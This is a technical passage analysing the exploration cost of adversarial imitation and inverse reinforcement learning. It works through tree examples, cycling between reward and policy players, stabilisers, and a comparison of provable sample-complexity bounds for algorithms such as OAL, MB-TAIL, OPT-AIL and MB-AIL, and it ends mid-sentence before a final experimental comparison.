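Wu, Swamy and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even when a dense reward is high along the expert's path and low everywhere else, a standard algorithm would still have to try every path to learn that the others earn little. This is true if the learner must establish that its policy is the best possible. If the expert's route earned 0.9 points per step, or 18 in total, an unexplored path might still earn up to 20, and only a search could rule it out. But if the route earns the maximum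 of one point at every step, no path can beat it, and a robot that knows the maximum can stop searching. With partial credit, a learner can therefore find a good policy easily, but it may still have to search widely to verify that the policy is a best response.

The most questionable premise is that the learner ignores the demonstrations while it searches. A single recording of the expert contains all 20 correct buttons. Because the tree has one starting point and neither the expert nor the environment is random, a learner that copies the recording reaches the leaf every time without practice. Copying is less reliable in other environments.

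In both templates, the demonstrations reach the policy player only through the reward function. The reward player uses them to determine which leaf to reward, and the policy player then spends millions of steps searching for a route that the demonstrations already contain. Ren and colleagues call it suboptimal that the standard recipes "completely ignore the expert demonstrations during policy optimization". The theorem is therefore about the templates, not about how hard it is to imitate an expert.

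A lower bound by Li and colleagues is consistent with this. It applies to imitation algorithms in general and contains a factor of e^−N, where N is the number of demonstrations, so going from one demonstration to five makes the bound about 55 times smaller. A smaller lower bound means that demonstrations could replace interaction, as they do on the tree, but it doesn't prove that the amount of interaction needed falls.

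### One hard search, not one per round

The theorem's bound is |A|^H however many rounds the game lasts. Swamy and colleagues write that the dual learner faces a fresh problem in every round, but the theorem doesn't support multiplying the work of one search by the number of rounds. Working out the reward player's choices on the tree suggests that a stronger bound would need a different example.

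Let q(ℓ) be the probability that the learner ends an episode at leaf ℓ, and let e be the expert's leaf. The reward player picks the function with the largest value of J(π_E, f) − J(π, f), and its options are:

| Leaf that pays | Expert's score | Learner's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| e | 1 | q(e) | 1 − q(e) |
| Any other leaf ℓ | 0 | q(ℓ) | −q(ℓ) |

The first difference is positive as long as the learner sometimes misses e, and the second difference is never positive. A best-responding reward player therefore chooses the expert's leaf in every round until the learner reaches it reliably.

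In the primal template, this makes every reward, and so the average, equal to r. The proof's case in which leaf A has come up once and leaf B twice never arises. In the 2023 pseudocode, the first reward is arbitrary, so one stray leaf can enter the average, but from the third reward onwards the expert's leaf gives more reward. The theorem's conclusion still holds because the robot has to find e, but after that it has no reason to search for a new target.

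The dual template needs a small extension, because a reward player can't take small steps between functions that each reward a single leaf. Suppose the player can also use weighted mixtures of these functions, and starts with equal weights. Each gradient step moves weight from the leaf the learner reached to the expert's leaf. After one round, the expert's leaf has the highest reward, and it keeps the highest reward until the learner finds it. Once the learner does, it scores the same as the expert under every f, so the gradient is zero and the reward stops changing.

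An unlucky start adds at most one more leaf for the robot to find. If all the weight begins on a wrong leaf X and each step moves 1% of it, the expert's leaf overtakes X after 50 rounds, so the robot has two leaves to find over the whole game. The template as written would search for X again in each of those 50 rounds, but only because it computes every policy from scratch. A robot that remembered the way to X would not need to repeat the search.

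The F in the proof doesn't meet the paper's assumption that F contains −f whenever it contains f. With the negatives included, a learner that always ends at the same wrong leaf ℓ gives the reward player two equally good options: add one point at e or deduct one at ℓ. If the reward player always chose the deduction, the reward would change every round. But avoiding a known leaf is easy, so a primal learner that averages past rewards would rule out one leaf per round, for up to a million rounds. This is still a single search of the tree, spread over many easy rounds. The tie also requires the learner to be completely predictable, because if it sometimes ends at a third leaf, adding the point at e is strictly better.

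Ren and colleagues describe the same class of single-leaf rewards and write that the learner has to explore the entire tree "at each iteration". Their more cautious statement, that any adversarial method may have to solve a hard exploration problem "at least once", matches the theorem. The learner would face a new hard search in every round only if the class F gave the reward player a reason to keep moving the reward between leaves.

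## What changes when the reward keeps moving

A small change to the tree gives the reward player an incentive to keep moving the reward. If some other leaf always has a higher reward than the expert's, the learner goes to that leaf, and the reward player then moves the extra reward elsewhere.

### Four leaves and three decoys

Ren and colleagues illustrate this with a tree that has four leaves. The expert always ends at leaf E. Every reward function in F pays at E and at exactly one of the other leaves, A, B or C, which act as decoys. In their version both leaves pay one point, which would make the expert's path tie for best, although they describe the expert as not optimal under any reward in F. Letting the decoy pay 2 makes that description true. (Halving every payment would bring the rewards back between −1 and 1 and change nothing else.)

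| Reward function | E | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f_A | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| f_B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| f_C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Average of the three | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Suppose both players best-respond. Under f_A, the learner goes to A and collects 2 points, one more than the expert. With the learner at A, f_B and f_C each give the expert one point more than the learner, so the reward player switches to f_B. The learner moves to B, the reward player switches to f_C, and after C the cycle starts again at A. The learner never goes to E. An equal mixture of its three policies earns 2/3 of a point under every reward in F, a third of a point less than the expert, and playing more rounds doesn't close the gap.

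Taking past rounds into account doesn't necessarily help. A reward player that follows the leader picks the reward with the largest total gap between expert and learner so far. If the learner has gone to A in n of the first t rounds, that total is t − 2n for f_A, so the reward player always picks the decoy the learner has visited least. The learner then goes to that decoy, and the cycle continues. The reward player loses a point every round, while keeping any one of the three rewards fixed would have gained it an average of a third of a point per round. Its average regret therefore stays at 4/3 however long the game lasts.

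Changing the reward gradually can end the cycle. The expert's path is optimal under the average of the three rewards, although it isn't optimal under any of them separately. A dual method that takes small steps can find such a mixture. Suppose it starts at f_A and in each round moves one percentage point of weight from f_A to the other two rewards, for as long as the learner keeps going to A. After 51 rounds the reward at A has fallen to 0.98, and the learner switches to E. Every reward in F then gives the learner and the expert the same value, so the weights stop changing.

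A primal learner that maximises the average of past rewards also goes to E after each decoy has come up once, but it may not stay there. When the learner is at E, the expert's lead is zero under all three rewards, so any of them is a best response. If the reward player picked f_A twice more, the average reward at A would rise to 1.2 and the learner would leave E again.

As on the larger tree, the learner knows what each leaf pays but not which buttons lead to it. In the worst case it tries every leaf before it finds the one it wants:

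| What the learner looks for | Leaves tried, of four | Leaves tried, of 2^H |
|---|---|---|
| The first decoy | 4 | 2^H |
| Each later decoy, if it forgets the tree between rounds | 4 | 2^H |
| All the decoys in one full cycle | 12 | (2^H − 1) × 2^H |
| E, under the averaged reward | 4 | 2^H |

With H = 20, a full cycle takes about 1.1 trillion tries, compared with about a million for one search. Nearly all of the difference comes from forgetting, because a robot that had mapped the tree could walk straight to each new decoy. Averaging the rewards also helps. Once three different decoys have come up, each has an average reward of only 2/3, however large the tree. Three searches are therefore enough if the reward player picks a new decoy each time, though the learner still has to search for E.

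### Searching, relearning and cycling

Ren and colleagues write that the adversary "repeatedly shifts the reward function" as the learner improves, which increases the number of interactions needed and makes training unstable. A moving reward can cause these problems in three ways, which need different remedies.

Whenever the reward moves to a place the learner can't yet reach, the learner has to use more interactions to search for it. This may happen in any round of a dual method, but it becomes less likely in the averaging version of the primal template as the average settles. GAIL spreads its search over many rounds, so the reward may move before the search is complete.

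A moving reward also makes the learner's earlier predictions wrong. Most practical learners keep a value estimate, a running prediction of how much reward will follow each action. Suppose the robot has learned that a button leading to A is worth 2 points, and the reward then moves to B, leaving the button worth nothing. If each new visit corrects a tenth of the remaining error, the estimate takes 22 visits to fall below 0.2. On a long route, the correction must also spread back from the leaf to the first junction. The robot has to relearn these values even if it knows every corridor.

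In a dual method, the reward stays fixed while the policy trains, so the value estimate has a fixed target until the round ends. A learner that starts each round from scratch has no old estimate to correct. Outdated value estimates are more of a problem for primal methods that take single policy steps, because the reward changes after every step, and a best-responding reward player may change it completely.

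Many learners also store their past steps and train on them repeatedly, so each stored step carries a reward from an earlier f. Ren and colleagues recompute these rewards with the current f whenever the policy trains. They report that this improved performance and that standard implementations don't do it. The algorithm in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, which comes with a proof, likewise uses the latest reward when it refits its value estimates to all past steps before each episode. This is valid because the reward doesn't affect where an action leads, so a stored step remains a correct record of the environment. Recomputing rewards keeps them up to date, but it can't supply steps the robot has never taken.

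The last problem, cycling, can occur with no search and no value estimate. Take the expert who uses the north corridor half the time and the south corridor the other half, and a robot that knows both. Let x be the learner's share of trips through the north corridor minus one half, and let y be how much more the reward function pays for north than for south. The policy moves towards whatever pays more, while the reward player lowers the reward for the corridor the learner uses too often:

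x ← x + ηy

y ← y − ηx

The players are in equilibrium when x and y are both zero. But if they update at the same time, each step multiplies their distance from that point by √(1 + η²), so they spiral outwards. With η = 0.1, they are 64% further away after 100 steps than when they started.

This spiral is a problem for methods like GAIL, in which both players take single gradient steps. If one player plays its best response instead, its choices swing between extremes while the other player changes slowly. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces such failures to generative adversarial networks, the image-generation method on which GAIL is modelled. It lists failure to converge, collapse onto a few behaviours, and settling at a suboptimal point.

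### A gap measured with a changing yardstick

Ren and colleagues support their account with a plot from primal training. It shows J(π_E, f_i) − J(π_i, f_i), the expert's lead over the current policy under the current discriminator, for the first 100,000 interactions. They take it as evidence that the reward player can consistently find differences and widen the gap, even as the learner slowly improves.

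How informative the plot is depends on how close the discriminator is to a best response. An exact best response maximises this gap, so the curve would equal the game loss L(π_i). Its values would be comparable across iterations even though f changes, and a rise would mean that the policy had become worse against its worst-case opponent. A neural network usually falls short of the maximum, so the curve is only a lower bound on the game loss and can rise because the discriminator has improved. Suppose the policy's game loss falls from 40 points to 30, while the share of it that the discriminator detects rises from 25% to 80%. The measured gap then rises from 10 to 24, although the policy is better. This is most likely early in training, because a discriminator with random starting weights can barely distinguish the learner from the expert.

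The score gap between expert and learner also depends on when it is measured. In the four-leaf cycle, the expert leads by one point just after the reward player moves and trails by one point just after the learner moves, even though the learner is no better or worse at imitating the expert. Ren and colleagues updated the discriminator every 10,000 policy steps in their main locomotion experiments, which ran for a million interactions. At that rate, the reward would change only about ten times in 100,000 interactions.

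The plot supports the claim that small policy steps don't stop the reward player from finding differences. But it can't show whether the learner is searching, correcting old estimates or cycling, since the gap would persist in any of these cases. Scoring every saved policy under every saved discriminator would be more informative. A learner making progress should improve under both old and new rewards, whereas a cycling learner would improve under some and get worse under others.

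### Discriminators that are too strong or too weak

Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, tested how the reward changes when the policy is fixed. They used Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), a relative of GAIL that teaches simulated humanoids from motion-capture recordings. After 2, 5 or 10 million samples of a walking task, they stopped updating the policy, kept training the discriminator, and recorded the rewards over several runs. The rewards varied widely, though less when the policy had trained for longer. Some of this variation may come from randomness in the runs rather than from changes in the discriminator, since the measurement combines the two.

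Another test added increasing amounts of noise to the expert's motions. On average, the discriminator's score fell with distance from the real data, but scores at any given distance varied widely relative to their mean. A learner that got slightly closer to the expert's motions could therefore receive a lower reward.

In their most telling experiment for primal methods, they retrained the discriminator against a frozen policy. Within 75 training iterations, it could distinguish the learner's motions from the expert's with perfect accuracy, and its scores for the learner's motions quickly dropped to zero. Retraining against a fixed policy is close to the best response that a primal method requires. But a reward that is equally low for everything the learner does gives no direction for improvement. GAIL's single discriminator step per round may therefore help keep the reward useful.

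It is less clear that a moving reward makes the final policy worse. Diwan and colleagues compared AMP with their own method, NEAR, which learns its reward functions from the expert data before the policy starts training. After the same number of interactions (60 to 100 million, depending on the task), the two methods had the same average error in body position on walking, and NEAR had a slightly lower error on running. AMP had the lower error on the other four motions, including a spin kick (0.58 against 0.78). NEAR matched the expert's smoothness of movement more closely on four of the six motions. NEAR's reward also moves somewhat, since it switches to sharper versions as the learner improves, and the learner's return often drops when it switches. Diwan and colleagues leave open why adversarial methods do about as well despite their problems.

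The formula that turns the discriminator's output into a reward also matters. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, studied it separately. A well-trained discriminator estimates ℓ, the logarithm of how many times more often the expert visits a state-action pair than the learner does. GAIL's reward, rewritten in terms of ℓ, is log(1 + e^ℓ). The researchers kept the other training settings fixed and had a language model propose 200 alternatives, which they tested on a simple version of the game Space Invaders. The best one was

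f = ½ × sigmoid(ℓ) × (tanh(ℓ) + 1)

which always lies between 0 and 1. Its normalised return was 12.5% higher than GAIL's on that game, where results were averages over 16 runs. It also had the highest mean score on a set of simulated robots that had played no part in the search, although the existing formula that uses ℓ itself as the reward had a slightly higher median.

The researchers suggest that GAIL's formula rewards poor behaviour too much. Most of the learner's visits had ℓ between −1 and 0, and the researchers associate values near −2 with almost random actions. At −2, GAIL gives a reward of 0.13, or 18% of its reward for a perfect match. The new formula gives 0.002, less than 1% of its reward for a match. On one simulated robot, GAIL's policy also remained more random during training. Part of GAIL's instability may therefore come from a formula chosen before training begins, rather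 than from the contest between the players.

A discriminator can also be too weak, even when the training curves look healthy. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) trained GAIL on a simulated version of Klask, a table game in which two players hit a ball with pegs they move by magnet. To keep training stable, they paused the discriminator whenever it became too accurate on the learner's samples. Over about 5 million steps, its loss was around 0.68 and its accuracy 55–60%. A discriminator that guesses has a loss of 0.69, but so does the best possible discriminator when the learner imitates the expert perfectly, so a loss near 0.69 doesn't show whether the discriminator is too weak.

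This learner was far from perfect. It drifted passively towards the centre of the board, and 20% of its games against itself ended with a peg in a goal, compared with 16% for a cloned policy. To find out what the discriminator had learned, the researchers took situations from the expert data and varied only the distance between peg and ball. The discriminator's output fell steadily as the distance grew, so it had learned a sensible feature of expert play. But its output ranged only from 0.00 to 0.09. Under GAIL's usual formula, that would change the reward per step from 0.69 to just 0.74.

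Sohm and colleagues warn against blaming the narrow range for the poor play. The expert's speed commands stayed within 0.2 metres per second, whereas the learner could go up to 1.0 and did so on 99.65% of steps, so the discriminator may have relied on speed alone. That would make its low accuracy surprising, because speed should have separated expert from learner almost perfectly. The researchers also evaluated only one trained GAIL policy, so another training run might turn out differently.

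### What stabilisers fix

Several remedies act directly on the way the two players update. An optimistic update counts the latest gradient twice and subtracts the one before it, which partly anticipates the opponent's next move. In the two-corridor game, this changes the policy's step to

x ← x + η(2y − y_previous)

with a matching change for y. After 100 steps with η = 0.1, the players are about 39% closer to equilibrium than at the start, instead of 64% further away. Ren and colleagues use an optimistic version of Adam, a standard training algorithm, for both players.

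*C-GAIL* (Luo, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) applies control theory, the mathematics of steering a system to a desired state. It models GAIL's training with differential equations and examines the point where the learner matches the expert exactly and the discriminator outputs ½ everywhere. At that point, training leaves the discriminator unchanged but still changes the policy. Every action earns the same reward, so GAIL's entropy bonus pushes the policy towards more random behaviour. GAIL with this bonus therefore can't settle at an exact copy of the expert. This differs from cycling, because training could still settle at a slightly more random policy.

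Their remedy adds a penalty of (k/2)(D − ½)² to the discriminator's objective, which pulls its output towards ½. Their proof covers only a simplified, single-step problem in which the policy also has a correction term. In that setting, training converges to the expert's policy if it starts close enough. The correction term requires the expert's action probabilities, which are unavailable during training, so the practical version omits it and has no convergence guarantee.

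The penalty still worked well in their tests on five simulated robots with four demonstrations each. Adding it to a more data-efficient variant of GAIL reduced swings in performance about tenfold on Ant and made training converge five times faster on Hopper. They measured training in gradient steps rather than interactions with the environment. The speedup should carry over to interactions if both versions take the same number of gradient steps per interaction, but these tests don't isolate how many interactions exploration requires.

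Other methods change the discriminator's data or timing. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which trains a language model to imitate a stronger one, mixes the learner's older outputs into the discriminator's training data so that it doesn't forget earlier mistakes. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) also mixes in older outputs, to reduce cycling, and *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines this with several discriminator steps per policy update and a cap on extreme rewards. Using older outputs moves the reward player closer to following the leader, but that wasn't enough to stop the cycle in the four-leaf example, so the size of the reward's steps also matters.

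*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) updates the discriminator only when the learner's recent adversarial reward is high enough. A more drastic option is to fix the reward before training the policy. *FMP* (2026) describes recent humanoid-robot methods that first train a generative model on motion data, then derive the reward from it. This removes the moving discriminator, but the robot still has to discover how to produce the motions.

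### Whether they reduce the search

Stabilisers can save interactions that the learner would otherwise waste on cycling or relearning old values. On the tree, though, none of them identifies the buttons that lead to the expert's leaf. An optimistic update made from episodes without reward still gives no direction, and neither does pulling the discriminator towards ½.

Gradient penalties are a partial exception. They limit how abruptly the discriminator's output can change between similar inputs, so a reward at one place spreads to its surroundings. In an open room, this could guide the robot towards the expert's route by rewarding it for getting closer. In a maze, it could also lead the robot into a dead end separated from that route by only a wall. On the tree, it wouldn't help, because the positions don't show which paths connect.

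Their measured effect is mixed as well. Chirra and colleagues tested GAIL on three simple video games, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert 1. With a gradient penalty, its average score was 0.73, compared with 0.85 without regularisation. The penalty raised the score on two games but lowered it on the third, Asterix, from 1.18 to 0.52. They used settings from earlier work, so tuning might change the result.

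*Provable Benefits of Regularization* gives the theoretical counterpart. Its algorithm penalises large rewards and keeps the policy close to a reference policy. For fixed penalty strengths, the error in this penalised game shrinks in proportion to 1/K + 1/N for K learner episodes and N demonstrations. Many earlier error bounds shrink only as 1/√K or 1/√N, though most of them concern the unpenalised gap to the expert. Despite the faster rate, the algorithm still needs its exploration bonus, and the bound also depends on a measure of how many distinct situations the learner must experience before it can predict the rest. If the learner keeps a separate value for every state and action, that measure grows with their number. The learner would have to do this on the tree, where the number of states grows exponentially with the horizon.

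Ren and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this distinction. Their baseline is GAIL with gradient penalties, optimistic updates, a different discriminator loss and a policy algorithm that reuses old data. It did far better than a popular implementation of GAIL on a simulated humanoid over a million interactions, although the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed. The same kind of baseline scored zero on two large mazes that a four-legged robot had to cross without any reward information. Exploration may not be the only reason, because a method that started episodes from states in the demonstrations also scored zero.

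## Whether the search must be repeated or can be done once

Ren and colleagues give only a minimum when they write that an adversarial method may have to solve a hard exploration problem "at least once". If the learner had to search again whenever the reward changed, a game of a thousand rounds could require a thousand searches. Several algorithms provably avoid repeating the search by rescoring stored steps under the new reward, because those steps remain correct records of the environment.

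### Reusing old steps under a new reward

Suppose the robot has recorded that one button at a junction leads to leaf A and the other to leaf B. The current reward function gives 2 points at A and none at B. If the reward player moves the 2 points to B, the robot can look up both leaves in the new function and swap the buttons' values without taking a step.

A stored step consists of a state s, an action a and the next state s′. The robot estimates the value of the action as f(s, a) + V(s′), where V(s′) is the reward it expects to collect from s′ onwards. When f changes, the robot has to recalculate both terms, which takes only computing time.

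The trick works because the learner can evaluate f anywhere. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a robot often finds out what a place pays only by going there, so after each change it would have to revisit both leaves. Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021), in *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, prove a guarantee for this setting. Their algorithm, OAL, changes the policy and the reward slightly after every episode. Over K episodes, its total shortfall against the expert under the worst reward is at most on the order of

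√(H⁴|S|²|A|K) + √(H³|S||A|K²/N)

for |S| states, |A| actions and N demonstrations. The left-hand term grows like √K, much as it does for algorithms that face a fixed reward, so the shortfall per episode shrinks even though the reward keeps moving. The right-hand term reflects the limited number of demonstrations, and more practice doesn't reduce it.

The learner still has to explore states it has never visited. It can do this throughout adversarial training, or map the whole environment before training starts.

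### Optimistic exploration, one episode at a time

An optimistic learner values an uncertain action as highly as its data allow. If it tries the action, either the result is good or the robot learns something that lowers the estimate. Dually Regularized AIL, the algorithm in *Provable Benefits of Regularization* from September 2026, shows how this works with a changing reward. Each round has five parts:

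1. *Value regression.* The algorithm works backwards from the last step of an episode to the first. At each step it fits a function that predicts the current reward plus the estimated value of the next state. It uses all past episodes and recalculates every target with the latest reward, slightly adjusted for the penalty on the reward player.
2. *Uncertainty bonus.* It adds a bonus to the predicted value of each action, which is larger where the past data say less about that value.
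3. *Policy update.* In each state, the new policy chooses an action with probability proportional to π_ref(a|s) × e^(Q(s, a)/τ). Here Q is the value including the bonus, π_ref is a fixed reference policy, and τ sets how strongly the policy keeps to it.
4. *One new episode.* The robot runs this policy once and stores the H steps.
5. *Reward update.* The reward rises where the expert went and falls where the learner has just been. A penalty on changing the reward grows as data accumulate, so the updates get smaller.

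A lower τ makes the robot favor higher-valued actions more strongly. If two buttons have values 3 and 1 and the reference policy presses each half the time, the robot presses the better button 88% of the time with τ = 1 and 98% of the time with τ = 0.5.

The bonus is β × D(z), up to a maximum, where z is a state-action pair, β is a constant chosen in advance, and

D²(z) = max over g₁, g₂ of (g₁(z) − g₂(z))² / [λ + Σ (g₁(z_j) − g₂(z_j))²]

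The sum runs over the past data for that step of the episode, λ is a small constant, and g₁ and g₂ are any two value functions the learner could have fitted. D is large if two functions can have nearly the same values on everything the robot has seen but different values at z. If the learner keeps a separate value for each pair, D² is about 1/n after n visits, so the bonus falls like 1/√n. An action the robot has never tried gets the highest value allowed.

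This resembles a dual method, since the reward changes gradually while the policy responds fully to the latest reward. But the policy player computes its response from stored data, so each round needs one episode instead of a full reinforcement learning run.

The proof also shows why a moving reward doesn't restart the search. It bounds the policy player's total error by a multiple of the sum of squared bonuses along the learner's path. Over successive visits to a single state-action pair, the squared bonuses are about β², β²/2, β²/3 and so on, which add up to 7.5β² over 1,000 visits and only 14.4β² over a million. The reward function doesn't appear in this sum, so the reward player can influence where the learner goes next but can't raise the uncertainty again at pairs the learner has already explored.

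The guarantee depends on Bellman completeness, a strong assumption. The learner's class of value functions must contain the correct regression target for every pairing of a reward the reward player might choose with an estimate of later value the algorithm might produce. Otherwise, rescoring old steps can give wrong values, even if the class worked well for the previous reward.

### Other ways to be optimistic

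OAL uses a bonus based on visit counts. Shani and colleagues ran it in a small test environment with and without the bonus, for the same number of episodes, and averaged 400 runs for each number of demonstrations. The shortfall over training was consistently lower with the bonus, even when the learner started from a model of the environment estimated from the demonstrations.

Earlier work by Abbeel and Ng argued against deliberate exploration in a related setting where the learner can observe the true reward. Shani and colleagues reply that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee needs on the order of 1/ε³ demonstrations for an error of ε. With that many, the learner can tell from the demonstrations what happens in the states the expert can reach. With fewer, it may not know the effects of its actions even near the expert's route.

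Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Provably and Practically Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with General Function Approximation*, do without an explicit bonus. Their algorithm, OPT-AIL, chooses the value function Q that minimises

(error on all past steps under the current reward) − λ × (highest value Q gives at the start)

Raising the value of a route increases the error if the route is well tested, but not if it is untested. The chosen function therefore tends to predict high rewards where the robot has no evidence against them, which leads the robot to take those untested routes.

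MB-AIL, Li and colleagues' algorithm, is optimistic about the environment itself. It keeps every model of the environment whose log-likelihood on past data is within β of the best model's, then picks the model and policy that together give the highest reward. Suppose β is 2 and a button has led to the same room ten times out of ten. Judged on this button alone, a model is kept if it gives that outcome a probability of at least 0.82. After 100 presses with the same result, the threshold is 0.98. For a button the robot has never pressed, any outcome remains possible, including a direct route to the reward.

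### Mapping the environment before the game

The alternative is reward-free exploration, which *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) divides into two phases. The robot first explores without a reward. It then receives a reward function, possibly designed by an adversary, and must compute a near-optimal policy from its records alone. This is possible only if it has visited every state-action pair that a policy can reach with significant probability.

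Without a reward, the robot can use its uncertainty to decide where to go. The algorithm in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) gives the learner a temporary reward proportional to its uncertainty about each state and action. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) aims to reduce the error in the estimated value of any policy under any reward function.

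A map of that quality is enough for the imitation game. *Provably Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with Unknown Transitions* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses such a map in an algorithm called MB-TAIL. After the mapping phase, the algorithm plays an ordinary dual game inside the learned model, computing each best response by planning. For the open grid described earlier, with 841 squares, four moves and 20 steps, the paper's bound is about 1.3 million rounds for an error of one point, ignoring constants. The robot does not have to move during any of these rounds.

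MB-TAIL also uses the demonstrations more efficiently. It clones the expert from half of them and runs the clone in the environment to measure how often it follows paths that this half covers. It uses the other half to estimate how often the expert leaves those paths. The method assumes the expert is deterministic, so a single demonstration of its action in a state shows what it always does there.

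Mapping first can waste effort. An optimistic learner can skip a wing of the maze if even the most favourable guess about it is worse than a route it already knows, but a reward-free learner has to map the wing because the reward might later be there. Even so, MB-TAIL has a better worst-case bound than OAL for finite state spaces, and it outperformed OAL on a small test problem with 100 demonstrations and the same number of interactions. Its better use of the demonstrations may explain part of that lead.

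### Comparing the guarantees

The table gives the number of demonstrations and learner episodes that suffice for an error of at most ε. It omits constants, logarithmic factors and terms that matter less when ε is small. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and each step gives a reward of up to 1. C_R, C_Q and C_P are the logarithms of the effective numbers of reward functions, value functions and environment models in the learner's classes. As before, d measures how many distinct situations the learner must experience. The variance of the total reward is σ_E² for the expert and at most σ² for any policy, in each case under the reward function that makes the variance largest.

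| Method | Demonstrations | Learner episodes | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAL (2021) | H²S/ε² | H⁴S²A/ε² | Finite number of states |
| MB-TAIL (2023) | H^1.5 S/ε | H³S²A/ε² | Finite number of states, deterministic expert |
| OPT-AIL (2024) | H²C_R/ε² | H⁴d(C_Q + C_R)/ε² | Bellman completeness, true reward in the class |
| MB-AIL (2025) | σ_E²C_R/ε² | (H² + σ²(dC_P + C_R))/ε² | True environment in the class and the same at every step |
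| Dually Regularized AIL (2026) | HC_R/ε | H⁵dC_Q/(τε) | Bellman completeness, fixed penalties, ε measures the regularised gap |

The OAL row uses the conversion by Xu, Li and colleagues. Dividing the original bound by K would give a larger demonstration count, H³SA/ε². The MB-AIL row rescales the results of Li and colleagues because they are stated for a total reward of at most 1. In the lower three rows, only the rates in ε are directly comparable, because definitions of d differ between papers and C_Q in the last row also covers the possible bonuses.

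For episodes of 100 steps, the bound for MB-TAIL requires a hundredth as many episodes as OAL's and, with an error of half a point, a twentieth as many demonstrations. MB-AIL can improve further when there is little randomness. If the environment and all the policies are deterministic, both variances are zero, and its requirements grow only like 1/ε, apart from the error of the reward player's own updates.

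### A faster rate for a different objective

The 1/ε rate of Dually Regularized AIL applies to the error in the penalised game described earlier (the regularised gap), not to the ordinary gap between learner and expert.

The definitions show how the two errors are related:

ordinary gap ≤ regularised gap + τ × KL + αH/2

Here α is the strength of the reward penalty, and KL is the total difference between the expert's action probabilities and the reference policy's over an episode. For a deterministic expert and a random reference policy, KL is H × ln|A|. With 100 steps, two actions, and τ and α both at 0.1, the two extra terms allow a shortfall of about 12 points, however long the robot practises.

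To remove that shortfall, τ and α must shrink with the target error. But the number of episodes is proportional to 1/(τε), and the number of demonstrations grows like 1/(αε) when α is small. If both penalties are proportional to ε, both bounds return to 1/ε². *Provable Benefits of Regularization* also warns that its rates don't carry over directly to the ordinary gap. The result shows that the regularised problem is easier to learn, which is useful if the designer wants the penalties as part of the objective.

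### Polynomial bounds on an exponential tree

The number of states in the tree grows exponentially with the horizon, so bounds that are polynomial in the number of states are consistent with the bound of |A|^H interactions on the tree.

For a tree with 20 junctions on each path and ε = ½, MB-TAIL's formula gives roughly 3 × 10^17 episodes, ignoring constants, although pressing every sequence of buttons takes only about a million episodes. The formula's figure is so large because it also covers environments where chance affects every move and the robot has to estimate many probabilities.

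Measuring complexity by the logarithm of the number of models doesn't help either. If each of the tree's 1,048,575 junctions has two possible wirings, the learner needs a class of at least 2^1,048,575 models. The natural logarithm of that number is still about 727,000, and this logarithm doubles with every extra step. The deterministic case of MB-AIL removes the terms that depend on variance but keeps the one that depends on this logarithm.

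The theory therefore shows that the amount of interaction doesn't have to be multiplied by the number of rounds, but a single search can still be exponentially long. Ren and colleagues' phrase "at least once" is consistent with every upper bound in the table.

### How much interaction is unavoidable

An upper bound shows only that a certain amount of practice is enough. By the lower bound of Li and colleagues mentioned earlier, if the total reward is at most 1, the number of learner episodes must be at least on the order of

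σ² (log|P|)² e^(−N) / ε²

where |P| is the number of possible environments. For a fixed, very small number of demonstrations, this matches the 1/ε² in their upper bound.

In the proof's environment, the robot's first move decides whether it spends the rest of the episode in a state that can give reward or in one that never does. That move combines many yes-or-no choices, and each correct choice slightly raises the chance of success. The robot has to measure many small effects from noisy outcomes, but unlike in a deep maze, it never has to get a long sequence of moves right before it learns anything. The bound therefore doesn't show that imitation requires a search like the one on the tree.

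This bound soon becomes negligible as the number of demonstrations N grows, because of the factor e^(−N). For example, if log|P| is 100, σ is 0.5 and the target error is 0.001, then ignoring constants, the formula gives about 920 million episodes with one demonstration, 110,000 with ten and fewer than one with 22.

The same theorem requires at least on the order of σ²/ε² demonstrations, which is 250,000 in this example. With that many, the lower bound on interaction is effectively zero. The bound can matter only in narrower problems, where a few demonstrations are enough to identify the reward but not the environment. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* also argues that interaction can't be necessary for imitation in general, because cloning can succeed without it.

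### Approximate optimism in neural networks

Nobody can calculate these forms of optimism exactly for large neural networks. D(z) requires searching over all pairs of networks that nearly agree on past data, and MB-AIL requires finding the best combination of policy and model. Xu, Zhang and colleagues left earlier bonus-based methods out of their experiments because the bonuses are hard to implement with neural networks.

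The practical version of OPT-AIL takes gradient steps on both the reward and the values. Like earlier practical methods, it trains the reward on all the learner's past data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues show that this amounts to running the follow-the-regularised-leader algorithm, which gives the practice theoretical support.

The practical method is less optimistic than the theory, however. The exact method can raise the value of an untried button deep in the tree and carry that value back to the start. The practical method calculates its targets from a delayed copy of the value network, which stays fixed during each update, so the optimistic term raises the value at the start without directly raising the value of the untried button. Some of that increase may still carry over to similar situations, but it isn't guaranteed to reach the right branch.

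OPT-AIL nevertheless matched or beat the other methods, including one that Ren and colleagues developed, on all eight simulated control tasks, with 500,000 interactions and five runs each. On three of the tasks, including one with a running two-legged walker, only OPT-AIL reached expert or near-expert performance from a single demonstration. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of optimism, because the methods also differ in other ways.

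The practical version of MB-AIL trains several models of the environment on the same data. It runs the policy in each model and trains on the simulated run with the highest reward. This favours the more optimistic prediction when the models disagree about an unfamiliar place. But if they all make the same mistake, the method doesn't encourage the robot to go there and collect the data that would correct it.

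Li and colleagues compared it with OPT-AIL on three simulated robots, using 64 demonstrations and three runs:

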